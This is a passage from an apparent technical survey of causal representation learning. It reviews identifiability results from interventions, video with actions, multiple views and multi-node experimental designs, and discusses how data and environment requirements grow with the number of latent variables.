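| Result | Causal model | Mixing function | Interventions per variable | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One hard | Variables up to order and scale; graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any | Polynomial | One do-intervention | Variables up to order, shift and scale |
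| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian noise | Any smooth, invertible | One hard, target stays random | Variables up to order and scale; graph |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any, with faithfulness | Any smooth, invertible | Two hard, with known pairing | Variables up to order and elementwise change; graph |
| Varici and colleagues, linear case | Any | Linear | One hard | Variables up to order and scale; graph |
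| Varici and colleagues, general case | Any | Any smooth, invertible | Two hard, with unknown pairing | Variables up to order and elementwise change; graph |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Any, invertible in the noise | Any smooth, invertible | One hard, with before-and-after pairs | Variables up to order and elementwise change; graph |

### From a theorem to a training method

A proof that only one solution fits does not provide a way to find it. Buchholz and colleagues turned their theorem into a *contrastive* method, which trains a network to tell two kinds of data apart. For each intervention i, the network sees equal shares of observational and interventional samples and has to guess where each sample came from. The best possible guesser outputs the log-odds, which equal the log-density ratio. The theory specifies the form of this ratio, so they built the form into the last layer:

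g_i(x) = α_i − β_i h_i(x)² + γ_i h_i(x) + (w_i · h(x))².

Here h is the encoder, a neural network with one output per latent variable, and h_i is the output for the target of intervention i. The terms with β and γ describe the target's new distribution. The last term describes its old mechanism, so the vector w_i has nonzero entries only for the target and its direct causes. In the two-variable example, the log-odds for environment B are −½z2² + ½(z2 − z1)², which fits the formula with β = ½, γ = 0 and w proportional to (−1, 1).

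Training adjusts the encoder and the coefficients together. One penalty discourages causal cycles and another discourages unnecessary arrows. If training reaches the best solution, h returns the latent variables and the vectors w_i give the graph.

They tested the method on artificial data with ten variables, which a random neural network mixed into 100 measurements. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC), the average correlation between true variables and their best-matched learned coordinates, was 0.98, compared with 0.62 for an ordinary VAE. The learned graph had 1.6 errors on average, while an empty graph would have had 18.6. On simple computer-drawn images of five balls, with the balls' coordinates as the variables, the MCC was 0.94, compared with 0.31 for the VAE. With ten balls it was 0.89, and the graph had 11 errors. The researchers made the task somewhat easier by giving the method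 the number of variables and exactly one intervention on each, and by keeping as many arrows as they expected the true graph to have.

The interventions in these tests also shifted the mean of their targets. The theorem does not require this shift, but without it γ is zero, the encoder's outputs enter the formula only through squares, and training often gets stuck in a poor solution. Buchholz and colleagues repeated an experiment of Squires and colleagues with linear mixing and hard interventions that did not shift the mean of their targets. Their method scored an MCC of 0.05, compared with 0.90 when they used a linear encoder. The true variables were recoverable in both cases, so the low score reflects a failure of training. The method also failed later on images from a real optical system.

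### How realistic the assumptions are

Hard interventions are rare outside controlled experiments. RNA interference, for example, reduces a gene's activity without cutting it off from whatever regulates it. Varici and colleagues note that in robotics, the possible angles of one joint may still depend on the other joints after an intervention. Such soft interventions can also differ in how much information they provide about the causal graph. If they change only the noise, as when Z2 := Z1 + U2 becomes Z2 := Z1 + 2U2, then Z1 and Z2 − Z1 are independent in every environment, and the arrow from Z1 to Z2 can't be detected. Buchholz and colleagues showed that when all interventions are of this kind, any causal graph is compatible with the data.

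Harder interventions are not always better, either. The proof by Ahuja and colleagues relies on do-interventions, which set variables to constants, but Buchholz and colleagues give a counterexample showing that their own theorem would not hold under such interventions. Someone planning an experiment therefore has to choose the theorem first, which requires a guess about the mixing function.

Most of the theorems allow unknown targets, meaning that the learner need not know which variable an intervention changed. Someone must still ensure that each intervention changes only one variable and that at least one intervention changes each variable. Squires and colleagues give the example of cells exposed to different small molecules, where each molecule would have to modify only one cellular mechanism. They do not expect all molecules to be this selective and suggest filtering out the others. They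 also offer a statistical test that relies on the linear model, in which an intervention on one variable can change the inverse covariance matrix by a matrix of rank at most 2.

Knowing which environments share a target is an even stronger assumption. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think it is reasonable when a laboratory runs the same experimental set-up twice with different settings. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) proved in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that, for interventions on single variables, this knowledge is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, apart from the variables' names.

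The mixing function must be invertible, so every image has to contain enough information to determine all the latent variables. Camera noise violates this requirement, but Buchholz and colleagues note that if the noise is additive and independent of the image, one can in theory remove its effect on the distribution and then apply the theorem. No such correction helps if a cow stands behind a barn, because the image does not determine the cow's position.

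Hidden confounding would undermine the first step of the derivation. The theorems assume independent noise terms, so the model must include every common cause of two latent variables. Suppose Z1 and Z2 do not affect each other but share a cause that affects the data only through them. A hard intervention on either variable then also changes its relation to the other, so the score difference is nonzero in both coordinates. With two Gaussian variables, a careful user would notice the problem, because in an acyclic model at least one of the two interventions must produce score differences that lie along a single line. In larger systems, confounding could be mistaken for an extra arrow in the causal graph.

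Several of the proofs also require densities that are positive everywhere, which excludes yes-or-no variables such as whether a picture contains a cow. These proofs therefore don't apply to the farm example with its three equations, although a version that used the amount of grass and the size of the herd could come closer to meeting their requirements.

### General environments

More recent theorems cover changes that were not designed as clean experiments. Ng and colleagues define *general environments* as those in which interventions may be soft, their targets may be unknown, and several variables may change at once. They proved that such environments can reveal the complete causal graph if the mixing function is smooth and invertible.

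The proof uses third derivatives of the log-density. Suppose each variable equals a nonlinear function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. If a variable affects no others, the log-density is a parabola in that variable, and its curvature doesn't depend on the values of the other variables. If the variable does affect others, the curvature generally varies, because the variable also appears in their nonlinear equations. The learner can therefore identify the variables without effects, find their causes and repeat the search on the rest.

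This freedom requires many more environments. A chain of three variables needs at least 14, compared with seven for the general theorem of Varici and colleagues. The mechanisms must also change in sufficiently varied ways, and they cannot be linear in all environments. Ng and colleagues tested their method only on artificial data with three latent variables.

The algorithm in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) needs only as many environments as there are variables. Chen and colleagues assume that the mixing and the causal equations are linear, that the equations' weights vary enough between environments, and that at most one noise term is Gaussian. An earlier algorithm by Jin and Syrgkanis required each noise term to have the same distribution in every environment. Chen and colleagues drop this requirement,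 which they consider unrealistic for data from laboratories with different instruments. Their algorithm looks for a weighted sum of the measurements that, in every environment, is independent of what remains after regressing out the sum. Such a sum must be a variable without causes. The algorithm then removes that variable's influence and looks for the next one.

The proof by Ng and colleagues requires nonlinear mechanisms and Gaussian noise, while the one by Chen and colleagues requires linear mechanisms and non-Gaussian noise. A user who has never observed the latent variables may find it hard to judge which assumptions fit better.

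In both results, each learned coordinate may also mix a variable with its *surrounding parents*, which are direct causes that also directly affect everything the variable affects. In a chain from Z1 to Z2 to Z3, the coordinate for Z2 does not mix in Z1, because Z1 does not directly affect Z3. But a variable that affects nothing may remain mixed with any of its direct causes. If the amount of grass influences the size of the herd, and the herd influences nothing else in the model, the coordinate for herd size may still depend on the amount of grass. A classifier that uses this coordinate could fail on the beach as before, even though the learner has recovered the correct causal graph.

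## Proofs that use time, actions and multiple views

Unlike the unmatched pictures in most of the interventional theorems, every frame of a video after the first has a predecessor, and causes precede their effects. Let C1(t), ..., CK(t) be the causal variables in frame t, and let C(t) stand for all of them together. If no variable affects another within the same frame, and the noise terms are independent, then

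p(C(t) | C(t−1)) = p(C1(t) | C(t−1)) × ... × p(CK(t) | C(t−1)).

This is the iVAE's assumption, with the previous frame as the auxiliary variable. Suppose a camera photographs a pasture once a day, and cows go where the grass was long the day before. Grass length and herd size are correlated, but today's grass length and herd size are independent given yesterday's picture, as long as the effect of today's grazing doesn't show until tomorrow.

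### Changes over time as a signal

Time can help even when the latent variables do not affect one another. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, cut a recording into segments and trained a neural network to predict which segment each data point came from. The segment numbers serve as labels, so nobody has to label the data by hand.

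Suppose S1 and S2 are independent Gaussian signals with mean zero. Both have variance 1 in segment 1. In segment 2 the variance of S1 is 4, and in segment 3 both variances are 4. The best possible guesser has to know the log-density ratios between segments, and the mixing function cancels out of these ratios, as it does with interventions:

- Segment 2 against segment 1: ⅜ S1² − log 2
- Segment 3 against segment 1: ⅜ (S1² + S2²) − 2 log 2

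The network's last layer computes each ratio as a weighted sum of learned features plus a constant. If there are two features, they must therefore be weighted sums of S1² and S2² plus constants. Linear ICA can then separate the two squares. With n signals, the theorem requires at least n + 1 segments, and the variances must change independently enough of each other.

In principle, a user could also recover the signs of the signals, because the points where S1 = 0 divide the space of measurements into two halves, and the user could call one half positive. Hyvärinen and Morioka expect recovering the signs to be very difficult in practice.

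In simulations with 20 signals, their method recovered the signals' absolute values reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while the other methods they tried failed. Accuracy rose with the number of segments and fell as the mixing became more nonlinear. They also trained it on magnetic recordings of brain activity from nine resting volunteers. The resulting features were better than the other methods' features for identifying which sense, if any, was stimulated in separate sessions. The true sources of these recordings are unknown, so the result shows that the features are useful but not that they match those sources.

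*Learning Temporally Causal Latent Processes from General Temporal Data* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2021) models each latent variable as an unknown function of earlier latent variables and a noise term. The paper proves elementwise recovery under either of two conditions. If the functions can take any smooth form, the noise distributions must differ between at least 2n + 1 recorded regimes for n variables. If the influences are linear, a single regime is enough, but the noise must come from a family that includes the Laplace distribution and excludes the Gaussian.

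The latent variables can be identified in the linear case, even though one distribution was not enough before, because the past keeps changing. Given the previous frames, the possible present values form a cloud whose position depends on the past but whose shape is always the same. A nonlinear distortion of the latent space would generally make that shape vary with position, and non-Gaussian noise rules out rotations.

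Their method, LEAP, adds this structure to a variational autoencoder. A network calculates the noise term that must have produced each variable, given its past, and a penalty discourages dependence among the noise terms. If there are no hidden common causes, independence tests on the recovered variables give the graph, because every arrow must point forward in time. *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022) criticizes LEAP's regime condition as too limited because it requires the noise to change in every segment. Its method, TDRL, also uses fixed dynamics, changes in the causal influences and changes that affect the observations as a whole.

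### CITRIS: a record of what was acted on

A log of actions can replace some of these conditions on the distributions. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the learner knows which variables someone intervened on at each step. For example, suppose an agent in a room sometimes moves a ball and sometimes adjusts a lamp. Each training example consists of a frame, the next frame and two binary variables. I1 is 1 if the agent intervened on the ball, and I2 is 1 if it intervened on the lamp. From I2, the learner knows whether the agent adjusted the lamp, but not how bright it became.

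The variables follow a *first-order Markov* process, in which each variable depends on the previous frame and on nothing earlier:

Ci(t) := fi(C(t−1), noise).

The equations stay the same throughout the video, except that an intervention, which can be soft, may change the equation of its target. Each frame must also contain enough information to determine all the variables. A still picture doesn't show velocity, so in their version of Pong, Lippe and colleagues encoded the ball's velocity in an extra image channel.

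CITRIS has to find the variables without being given the number of coordinates each one needs. A position in space takes three, and an angle is easier to model with two. The encoder therefore produces more coordinates than necessary, and a learned *assignment* puts each one in a group. In the example, group 1 is for the ball, group 2 for the lamp and group 0 for anything the interventions do not affect, such as camera noise.

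Training maximizes the probability of each new frame, given the previous frame and the switches. For an invertible encoder, the logarithm of this probability is

log p(x(t+1) | x(t), I(t+1)) = log |det J| + Σ log p(zi(t+1) | z(t), Ii(t+1)).

Here zi is the i-th group of coordinates, and the sum runs over all groups, including group 0, whose switch is always off. The term with J, the matrix of the encoder's derivatives, corrects for how much the encoder stretches or squeezes space. Each group can depend on the whole previous frame but only on its own switch.

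This restriction separates the variables. Suppose the encoder put the sum of the ball's position and the lamp's brightness into group 1. Whenever the agent adjusted the lamp, the distribution of that sum would change, but the model for group 1 could not predict the change without access to I2. The new frames would therefore be less probable under this encoder than under one that separates ball and lamp.

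The argument fails if I2 can be determined from I1. For example, if the agent always acts on both objects together, the model for group 1 can use its own switch to predict that the lamp has changed. The theorem therefore requires that no switch be a function of another, which also rules out an agent that alternates strictly between the two objects.

Several encoders may still fit equally well, because information that no intervention affects could go into any group. CITRIS chooses the encoder that puts as much information as possible into group 0. For example, suppose a ball moves freely within one of two boxes, and an intervention moves it to the same spot in the other box. The intervention affects which box the ball is in but not its position within the box, so CITRIS assigns the box to the ball's group and the position to group 0. Lippe and colleagues call the part of a variable that the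 interventions affect its *minimal causal variable*. With different interventions, the same ball would have a different minimal causal variable, which fits the view of Jørgensen and colleagues that a model's variables should depend on the available actions.

The theorem guarantees that each group recovers its minimal causal variable up to an invertible transformation, which is a form of block-identifiability. Because each switch belongs to a known object, the user also learns which variable each group represents, whereas most other theorems leave the order unknown.

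One version of CITRIS is a variational autoencoder that learns the encoder and the assignment together. An extra classifier is trained to predict the switches from each group, which improves the separation. In another version, an ordinary autoencoder first learns to compress the images, and an invertible network then rearranges its codes into groups. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) found that CITRIS did not recover the true factors on images from a real optical system, but could not establish why.

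### Effects within one time step

When someone flips a light switch, the bulb lights up in the same video frame. Many effects are this fast at ordinary frame rates, so the variables in a frame are no longer independent given the previous frame. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) extended CITRIS to this case as iCITRIS in *Causal Representation Learning for Instantaneous and Temporal Effects in Interactive Systems*.

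The ambiguity from the two-sensor linear example then reappears. If C1 and C2 are independent, a learner that allows arrows within a frame could output C1 and C1 + C2 instead, and soft interventions may not rule this out.

iCITRIS needs slightly less than hard interventions. Its interventions must be *partially perfect*, which means that they cut the target off from its causes in the same frame but may leave its dependence on earlier frames. An example is Ci(t) := Ci(t−1) + noise. During such an intervention on C2, the sum C1 + C2 still depends on C1, so the learner can reject it. Lippe and colleagues proved that without interventions of this kind, a variable that may have causes in the same frame is not recoverable on its own.

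The learner also has to find the variables and the graph together, because it needs each to find the other. Among the models that fit best, iCITRIS selects those with the most information in group 0 and the fewest arrows. Early in training, the assignment of coordinates is almost random, so the method keeps the graph fixed for the first few passes through the data and then adjusts it slowly.

Partially perfect interventions with recorded targets are hard to arrange outside a simulator. In *On the Identification of Temporal Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) aim to avoid the interventions or grouped observations that other methods for fast effects require. They report successful recovery in simulations and good results in forecasting human motion, although forecasts cannot show whether the latent variables are the true ones.

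### BISCUIT: actions with unknown targets

A robot's log may record where its arm was at each moment but not which objects it affected. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023) require only such a log in *BISCUIT*. They assume each variable has two mechanisms, one for when the robot interacts with it and one for when it does not. A hidden switch selects the mechanism based on the log and the previous frame. The previous frame matters because an arm can push a ball only if the ball is in its way.

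Knowing that each variable has only two mechanisms can rule out rotations even when the noise is Gaussian. Suppose two variables have equal Gaussian noise, and an interaction raises the mean of its target from 0 to 1. Depending on the action, the pair of means is (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If we rotate the variables by 45 degrees, the first new coordinate is their sum divided by √2, so its mean can be 0, 0.71 or 1.41. Two mechanisms cannot produce three means, so the learner can reject the rotation.

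BISCUIT also needs few distinct actions. Each variable's switch is on or off under each action, which gives the variable a pattern across the actions. The theorem requires that no pattern be constant and that no two variables have identical or exactly opposite patterns. Four actions allow 16 patterns. Two are constant and the other 14 form seven pairs of opposites, so four actions can distinguish up to seven variables. In general, K variables need at least ⌊log2 K⌋ + 2 actions if the switches do not depend on the previous frame. LEAP's theorem with changing noise requires 15 regimes for seven variables.

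Most of these actions have to affect several variables at once, and the patterns alone are not always enough. An interaction must also either change more than its target's mean, such as the variance, or have an effect that depends on the previous frame differently for each variable. Objects that a robot arm hits usually meet the second condition, because each one's path depends on its own position and velocity. Lippe and colleagues name the restriction to two mechanisms as the theory's main limit. A real collision can have many outcomes, depending on the arm's speed and direction.

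During training, a small network predicts each hidden switch from the log and the previous frame's latent variables. Its output varies smoothly between off and on at first and gradually becomes closer to binary, because forcing it to be binary from the start gave worse results.

### Mechanism sparsity

Another way to use actions with unknown targets is to prefer representations in which each action changes little. Lachapelle and colleagues developed this idea in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2022). Suppose a robot has one action that opens a door by one unit and another that brightens a lamp by one unit. The following encodings contain the same information:

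| Encoding | Effect of the door action | Effect of the lamp action | Arrows from actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| door, lamp | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| door, door + lamp | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 3 |
| door + lamp, door − lamp | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 4 |

A penalty on the number of arrows therefore selects the encoding that separates the door from the lamp. The same penalty can also apply to arrows from earlier variables to later ones. Penalizing arrows turns the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis into a training objective, much as Schölkopf and colleagues suggested with their example of the finger and the cube.

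If actions are not sparse in the true variables, the penalty can favour the wrong encoding. Suppose the robot's only action raises both quantities by one unit, and neither quantity depends on earlier frames. The true encoding then has two arrows, while the encoding with the sum and the difference has one, because the action changes only the sum. The theorem excludes such cases by requiring, in Lippe and colleagues' summary, that each variable have a distinct set of direct causes. BISCUIT does not need this condition on the graph, but it does need the two mechanisms.

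### Several views of the same scene

Multi-view methods use observations that share some of their latent values exactly. One way to get such observations is *augmentation*, in which a program makes two altered copies of a photograph, for example with different colours or crops. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) call what the alterations leave unchanged *content* and what they change *style*.

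The encoder has to give both copies of a photograph nearly the same code while keeping the codes of different photographs as varied as possible. If a code depended on style, it would differ between the copies, and if it left out part of the content, it would be less varied than it could be. The optimal code therefore contains all of the content and nothing else, a result called block-identifiability. This result requires no interventions on the latent variables and holds even if content and style are strongly related.

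In the farm example, alterations that replace the background would isolate the cow even if almost every cow stands on grass. Zaazou and Thomas similarly pasted objects onto random backgrounds. Whoever chooses the alterations also decides what counts as content. Random crops, for instance, make an object's position part of the style, so a robot that must grasp the object would need a different encoder.

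Separate sensors can provide views too. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, allow each view to depend on only some of the latent variables. For example, a camera might record an animal and the light, a microphone the animal and the wind, and a weather station the light and the wind, so that each pair of sensors shares exactly one of the three. If each pair of encoders has to agree on what its two sensors share, the animal, the light and the wind become separate blocks in the representation. Such pairs are easier to collect than the before-and-after pairs of Brehmer and colleagues, because the sensors only have to record at the same moment. But each view must determine all the variables it depends on, and a microphone recording may not determine an animal's size.

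Style is usually not recovered, because nothing in the training objective constrains it. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) shows that style can be recovered as a block if it is independent of the content and the encoder keeps all the information in the image. This would not help with cows and grass, because the two are dependent.

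### How much work the causal assumptions do

The two requirements on the encoder in multi-view learning, agreement and completeness, also appear in other proofs. Yao, Rancati and colleagues built a general theorem from them. Suppose someone knows that certain data sets share a property of some latent variables, such as their values or their distribution. An encoder that preserves this property and loses no information about those variables then recovers them as a block. They count 30 existing results as special cases, which differ mainly in what stays the same:

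| Data | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Several views of one scene | Values of the shared variables |
| An intervention on one variable | Distribution of the variables that the target does not affect |
| Two different interventions on one variable | The target |
| Video with actions | How the untouched variables depend on the previous frame |
| Several prediction tasks | The variables that the tasks have in common |
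| One task in several environments | Error of the best predictor that uses the right variables |

The theorem requires the shared property to break as soon as any other variable enters the block, which is a demanding condition. Suppose Z1 and Z3 are independent standard Gaussians, and two environments differ only in the distribution of a third independent variable, Z2. If we rotate each pair (Z1, Z3) by an angle equal to Z2, the rotated pair depends on Z2 but has the same distribution in both environments, so a shared distribution is not enough here. If the environments were instead two views with the same values of Z1 and Z3 but different values of Z2, the rotated values would generally differ between the views, and the learner could reject the rotated pair.

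To test whether the shared property has to come from an intervention, Yao, Rancati and colleagues simulated a chain from Z1 to Z2 to Z3 and applied a change they call a "nintervention". They replaced Z2 with independent noise but let Z3 keep responding to the old value of Z2. This keeps the joint distribution of Z1 and Z3 the same, though it makes no sense as an intervention on Z2 because it removes the variable's effects as well as its causes. They then trained an autoencoder with a penalty on differences in the distribution of two of its coordinates, as some interventional methods do. A regression on these coordinates explained 86% of the variance of Z1, 87% of the variance of Z3 and 7% of the variance of Z2.

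The experiment is small, with three variables and linear causal equations, but it supports their view that the variables can be found because of the symmetry, whether or not it has a causal origin. The polynomial proof by Ahuja and colleagues also supports this view, since it works even for a selection of images with one background colour. In practice, a user who knows a symmetry can use it without arguing that it results from an intervention. Yao, Rancati and colleagues did so to improve estimates of a treatment's effect on ants.

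The unification does not directly include proofs in the tradition of nonlinear ICA with auxiliary variables, such as those for time-contrastive learning. These proofs depend on how distributions change. The unification also does not cover discrete variables or how much data a learner needs.

Causal assumptions still give a reason to expect a symmetry. If mechanisms are modular, an action on the lamp should leave the ball's behaviour unchanged. Finding the causal graph also often requires interventions or other explicitly causal assumptions, because a symmetry that isolates two blocks does not determine whether one affects the other. Yao, Rancati and colleagues therefore treat isolating the blocks and finding the graph as separate tasks.

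## How the data requirement grows with the number of variables

The examples so far have had two or three latent variables. A photograph of 20 animals has 100 if we use five numbers to describe each animal's position, size, heading and colour. Most of the theorems would then require at least 100 environments, so one could object that the approach cannot scale to realistic scenes.

The number of environments required depends on the theorem, but 2n + 1 is common for n latent variables, as in the theorems for LEAP and for the iVAE with Gaussian variables. Each variable contributes two quantities that can change, such as a mean and a variance, so the learner needs 2n independent changes to separate the variables, plus one environment as a baseline. Ng and colleagues let the latent variables affect one another, so the number of environments they need also rises with the number of links between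 variables.

| Type of theorem | Environments | 5 variables | 20 variables | 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One intervention per variable, plus observational data | n + 1 | 6 | 21 | 101 |
| Two interventions per variable | 2n | 10 | 40 | 200 |
| Sufficient changes in each variable | 2n + 1 | 11 | 41 | 201 |
| General environments, variables in a chain | 6n − 4 | 26 | 116 | 596 |
| General environments, every pair linked | (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 − 2 | 54 | 1,769 | 176,849 |

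These numbers are sufficient under each theorem's assumptions, but smaller numbers may also be enough. Squires and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, every variable needs its own intervention, but only for interventions on single variables. An automated laboratory might manage a few hundred experiments, but nobody could collect the 176,849 environments in the last row.

### Intervening on several variables at once

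Intervening on many variables at once can sharply reduce the number of environments needed. Suppose we number 100 variables in binary with seven digits. For each digit, one environment intervenes on every variable with a 0 in that place, and another on every variable with a 1. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some environment changes the first variable but not the second, and another does the reverse. This takes 14 environments instead of 100.

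*Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (Bing, Ninad and colleagues, 2023) proved that this condition on pairs is enough to recover all the variables up to order and scale. The theorem requires linear mixing and do-interventions, which hold their targets constant. It does not restrict the form of the causal equations or require observational data.

The learner searches for the linear encoder that loses no information and whose coordinates vary in the fewest environments. A coordinate that mixes Z1 and Z2 is constant only in environments that fix both. Some environment fixes Z1 but not Z2, and another fixes Z2 but not Z1, so the mixed coordinate varies in more environments than either variable alone. Any mixing therefore makes the encoder worse by this measure.

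Bing and colleagues give the number of environments as 2⌈log2 n⌉ for n variables, which is 6, 10 and 14 for n = 5, 20 and 100. The best designs need only 4, 6 and 9. For example, there are 20 ways to choose three of six environments, so each of 20 variables can be a target in a different trio. No trio contains another, so the condition on pairs holds. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2013) had already constructed optimal sets of experiments for variables that researchers can measure.

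Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005) showed in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that finding the causal graph can take about log2 n experiments even when all n variables are measured. Under other assumptions, *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) needs only two sufficiently different auxiliary environments for any number of variables, but the variables must be measured and must correspond one-to-one with their noise terms.

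The logarithmic designs also require interventions on many variables at once, about half of them in the binary scheme. *A Unified Experiment Design Approach for Cyclic and Acyclic Causal Models* (2022) gives a formula for the number of environments when each experiment can change at most M variables. For 100 variables and M = 10, the result is 20 environments. If M stays fixed, the number of environments must grow at least in proportion to the number of variables, because the experiments must target every variable at least once.

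Many real interventions leave their targets random, and then the guarantee is weaker. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions*, still need n + 1 environments, including the observational one. Their method uses the fact that the score difference for an intervention on several variables is the sum of the differences for each variable. Suppose three environments change {Z1, Z2}, {Z1, Z3} and {Z2, Z3}. Adding the first two differences and subtracting the third gives

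(D1 + D2) + (D1 + D3) − (D2 + D3) = 2 × D1,

where Di is the difference for an intervention on Zi alone. In this way the learner can reconstruct experiments that nobody performed. It needs n linearly independent sets of targets, and an intervention must change a variable's mechanism in the same way in every environment that includes it. With linear mixing and additive noise, hard interventions of this kind recover the variables up to order and scale. Soft ones leave each variable mixed with its ancestors.

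Varici and colleagues also showed that the condition on pairs is not enough for such random interventions. In their counterexample, data from one hard intervention on each of two variables fit both a model with an arrow between them and a model without one. But the counterexample leaves out observational data, with which the theorem of Squires and colleagues would recover both variables. It therefore does not rule out that a logarithmic number of random interventions is enough when combined with observational data. Varici and colleagues leave open which conditions are necessary.

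### From infinite data to finite samples

All these numbers are for a learner that knows the distribution in each environment exactly and finds the best-fitting model. Training can fail to find that model, as happened with Buchholz and colleagues' method on linear mixtures. Finite data are also a problem, because the proofs often depend on whether a quantity is exactly zero, and a finite sample gives only an estimate of it.

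Suppose we change the earlier two-sensor example so that Z2 := 0.01 × Z1 + U2 and a hard intervention on Z2 sets its variance to 4. With infinite data, the score differences still spread over a plane, which reveals the arrow from Z1 to Z2. But their standard deviation is only 0.01 in the direction of Z1, compared with 0.75 in the direction of Z2. If estimation errors are larger than 0.01, the learner cannot distinguish this plane from a line.

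*Sample Complexity of Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Acartürk, Varıcı and colleagues, 2024) gave the first bounds on how many samples are enough to recover the causal graph and the variables. It assumes linear mixing, observational data and one soft intervention per variable, but allows any form of causal equation. With the score estimator used in the paper, the bound for the variables grows with the fourth power of the required precision, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 16. Doubling the number of variables multiplies the bound for the graph by at least 16.

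The bound also depends on the strength of the weakest signal that the algorithm has to distinguish from zero. In simulations with up to ten variables, this strength fell exponentially as the number of variables grew. The bound is an upper bound, so a better algorithm might need far less data. Even with enough samples, the guarantee covers only ancestor relations, not the exact graph, and each recovered variable may be mixed with its direct causes.

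Varici and colleagues' tests of interventions on several variables show a similar decline. They used linear Gaussian models with ten measurements and 100,000 samples per environment. With hard interventions on four variables, the mean correlation coefficient was 0.98 and the estimated graph had 0.75 errors on average. With eight variables, the coefficient fell to 0.87 and the average number of errors rose to 9.7, while the true graphs had about 14 arrows.

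### Few environments and finite samples together

*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) gives finite-sample guarantees with a logarithmic number of environments. The latent variables follow linear causal equations, whose noise terms need not be Gaussian, and the measurements are noiseless linear mixtures of these variables. Interventions hold several variables constant, the learner does not know which ones, and the targets satisfy the same condition on pairs as in Bing and colleagues' theorem.

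The method uses only the covariance matrices of the measurements. Each variable produces a pattern across the sensors, called its mixing direction. When an intervention holds a variable constant, that variable no longer contributes to the covariance, and the remaining variation lies in the space spanned by the mixing directions of the free variables. The algorithm identifies the intervention targets from the dimensions of these spaces and their intersections. It then finds the mixing direction of Z1 by intersecting the spaces from all environments in which Z1 is free. This removes the other variables' directions, because each of those variables is held constant in at least one of these environments.

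To recover the causal graph, the method also needs observational data under two noise conditions. The ratio of a variable's noise variance in one condition to its noise variance in the other must be different for each variable. Once the mixing is known, comparing the covariance matrices from the two conditions gives the arrows in the graph.

Let N be the number of samples, p the number of measurements and r the largest number of variables that are free in any environment. If the samples are balanced across environments and the covariances are well behaved, the average error in the mixing directions is at most of the order

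√(r log(pN) / N).

The error thus falls roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The number of sensors matters only through a logarithm. To recover the whole graph with high probability, the weakest causal weight must be at least of the order

n √(log(pN) / N).

If the weakest weight stays fixed, the sufficient sample size therefore grows with the square of the number of variables. Going from 5 to 100 variables multiplies it by about 400, ignoring the logarithmic factor. The method needs fewer environments but many more samples from each.

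Lee and colleagues report no experiments, and their assumptions are strict. Measurement noise would generally make the data vary in every direction, so the method would first have to separate noise from signal. They suggest applying the method to experiments that perturb several genes in each cell, but the perturbations would have to fix each gene's activity rather than just reduce it. They present the linear result as a step towards nonlinear generative models, which it does not cover. Chen and colleagues mention this work as a natural direction for extending their linear theory, which assumes infinite data.

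### Computation and unknown dimensions

With linear mixing, having many sensors is not a major obstacle, because the measurements lie in an n-dimensional subspace and the learner can project them onto it before estimating anything else. Images generally lie on a curved surface, whose coordinates the learner must also find. Acartürk and colleagues chose their score estimator because they knew of no other with a finite-sample guarantee, and they leave nonlinear mixing to future work. Their simulations and those of Varici and colleagues used Gaussian data, whose score can be computed from a covariance matrix, so these tests avoided the hardest part of score estimation. The contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues needs no score estimates, but it has no finite-sample guarantee.

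Searching over graphs can also take a lot of computation. Five variables allow 29,281 acyclic graphs, and 20 allow more than 10^72. Most algorithms avoid trying them all by finding the causal order one variable at a time. Nonlinear models still require repeated fitting. The algorithm of Ng and colleagues fits a new model in each of n − 1 rounds, so 100 variables would take 99 rounds.

When it is unknown which variable each intervention targets, an exponential search can again be necessary. The algorithm of Varici and colleagues tries whole-number combinations of the environments' score differences to reconstruct the effect of changing one variable. By their worst-case formula, this takes up to about 84,000 checks for five variables and more than six billion for seven. Their largest test had eight variables. Lee and colleagues avoid this search because their interventions hold variables constant,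 which produces a simpler pattern in the data.

The number of latent variables may be unknown. Chen and colleagues assume the user knows it, and suggest estimating it with existing factor analysis methods if not. In Bing and colleagues' theorem, the learner may use too many coordinates, and any extra ones are zero or copies of true variables. The number is harder to estimate when the mixing is nonlinear and the images are noisy. An error also affects the experimental design, because it is hard to check that every variable has been a target without knowing how many there are.

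### Recovering only some of the variables

Defenders of the approach can reply that few tasks need all 100 variables. A robot that adjusts a lamp, for example, may not need the position of every chair.

Several theorems support this reply. Multi-view methods and CITRIS can leave many variables together in one block. In the polynomial setting of Ahuja and colleagues, each do-intervention isolates its own target, so three interventions can recover three of 100 variables. The encoder must still represent the other 97 in some form, so this reduces the number of experiments more than the amount of computation.

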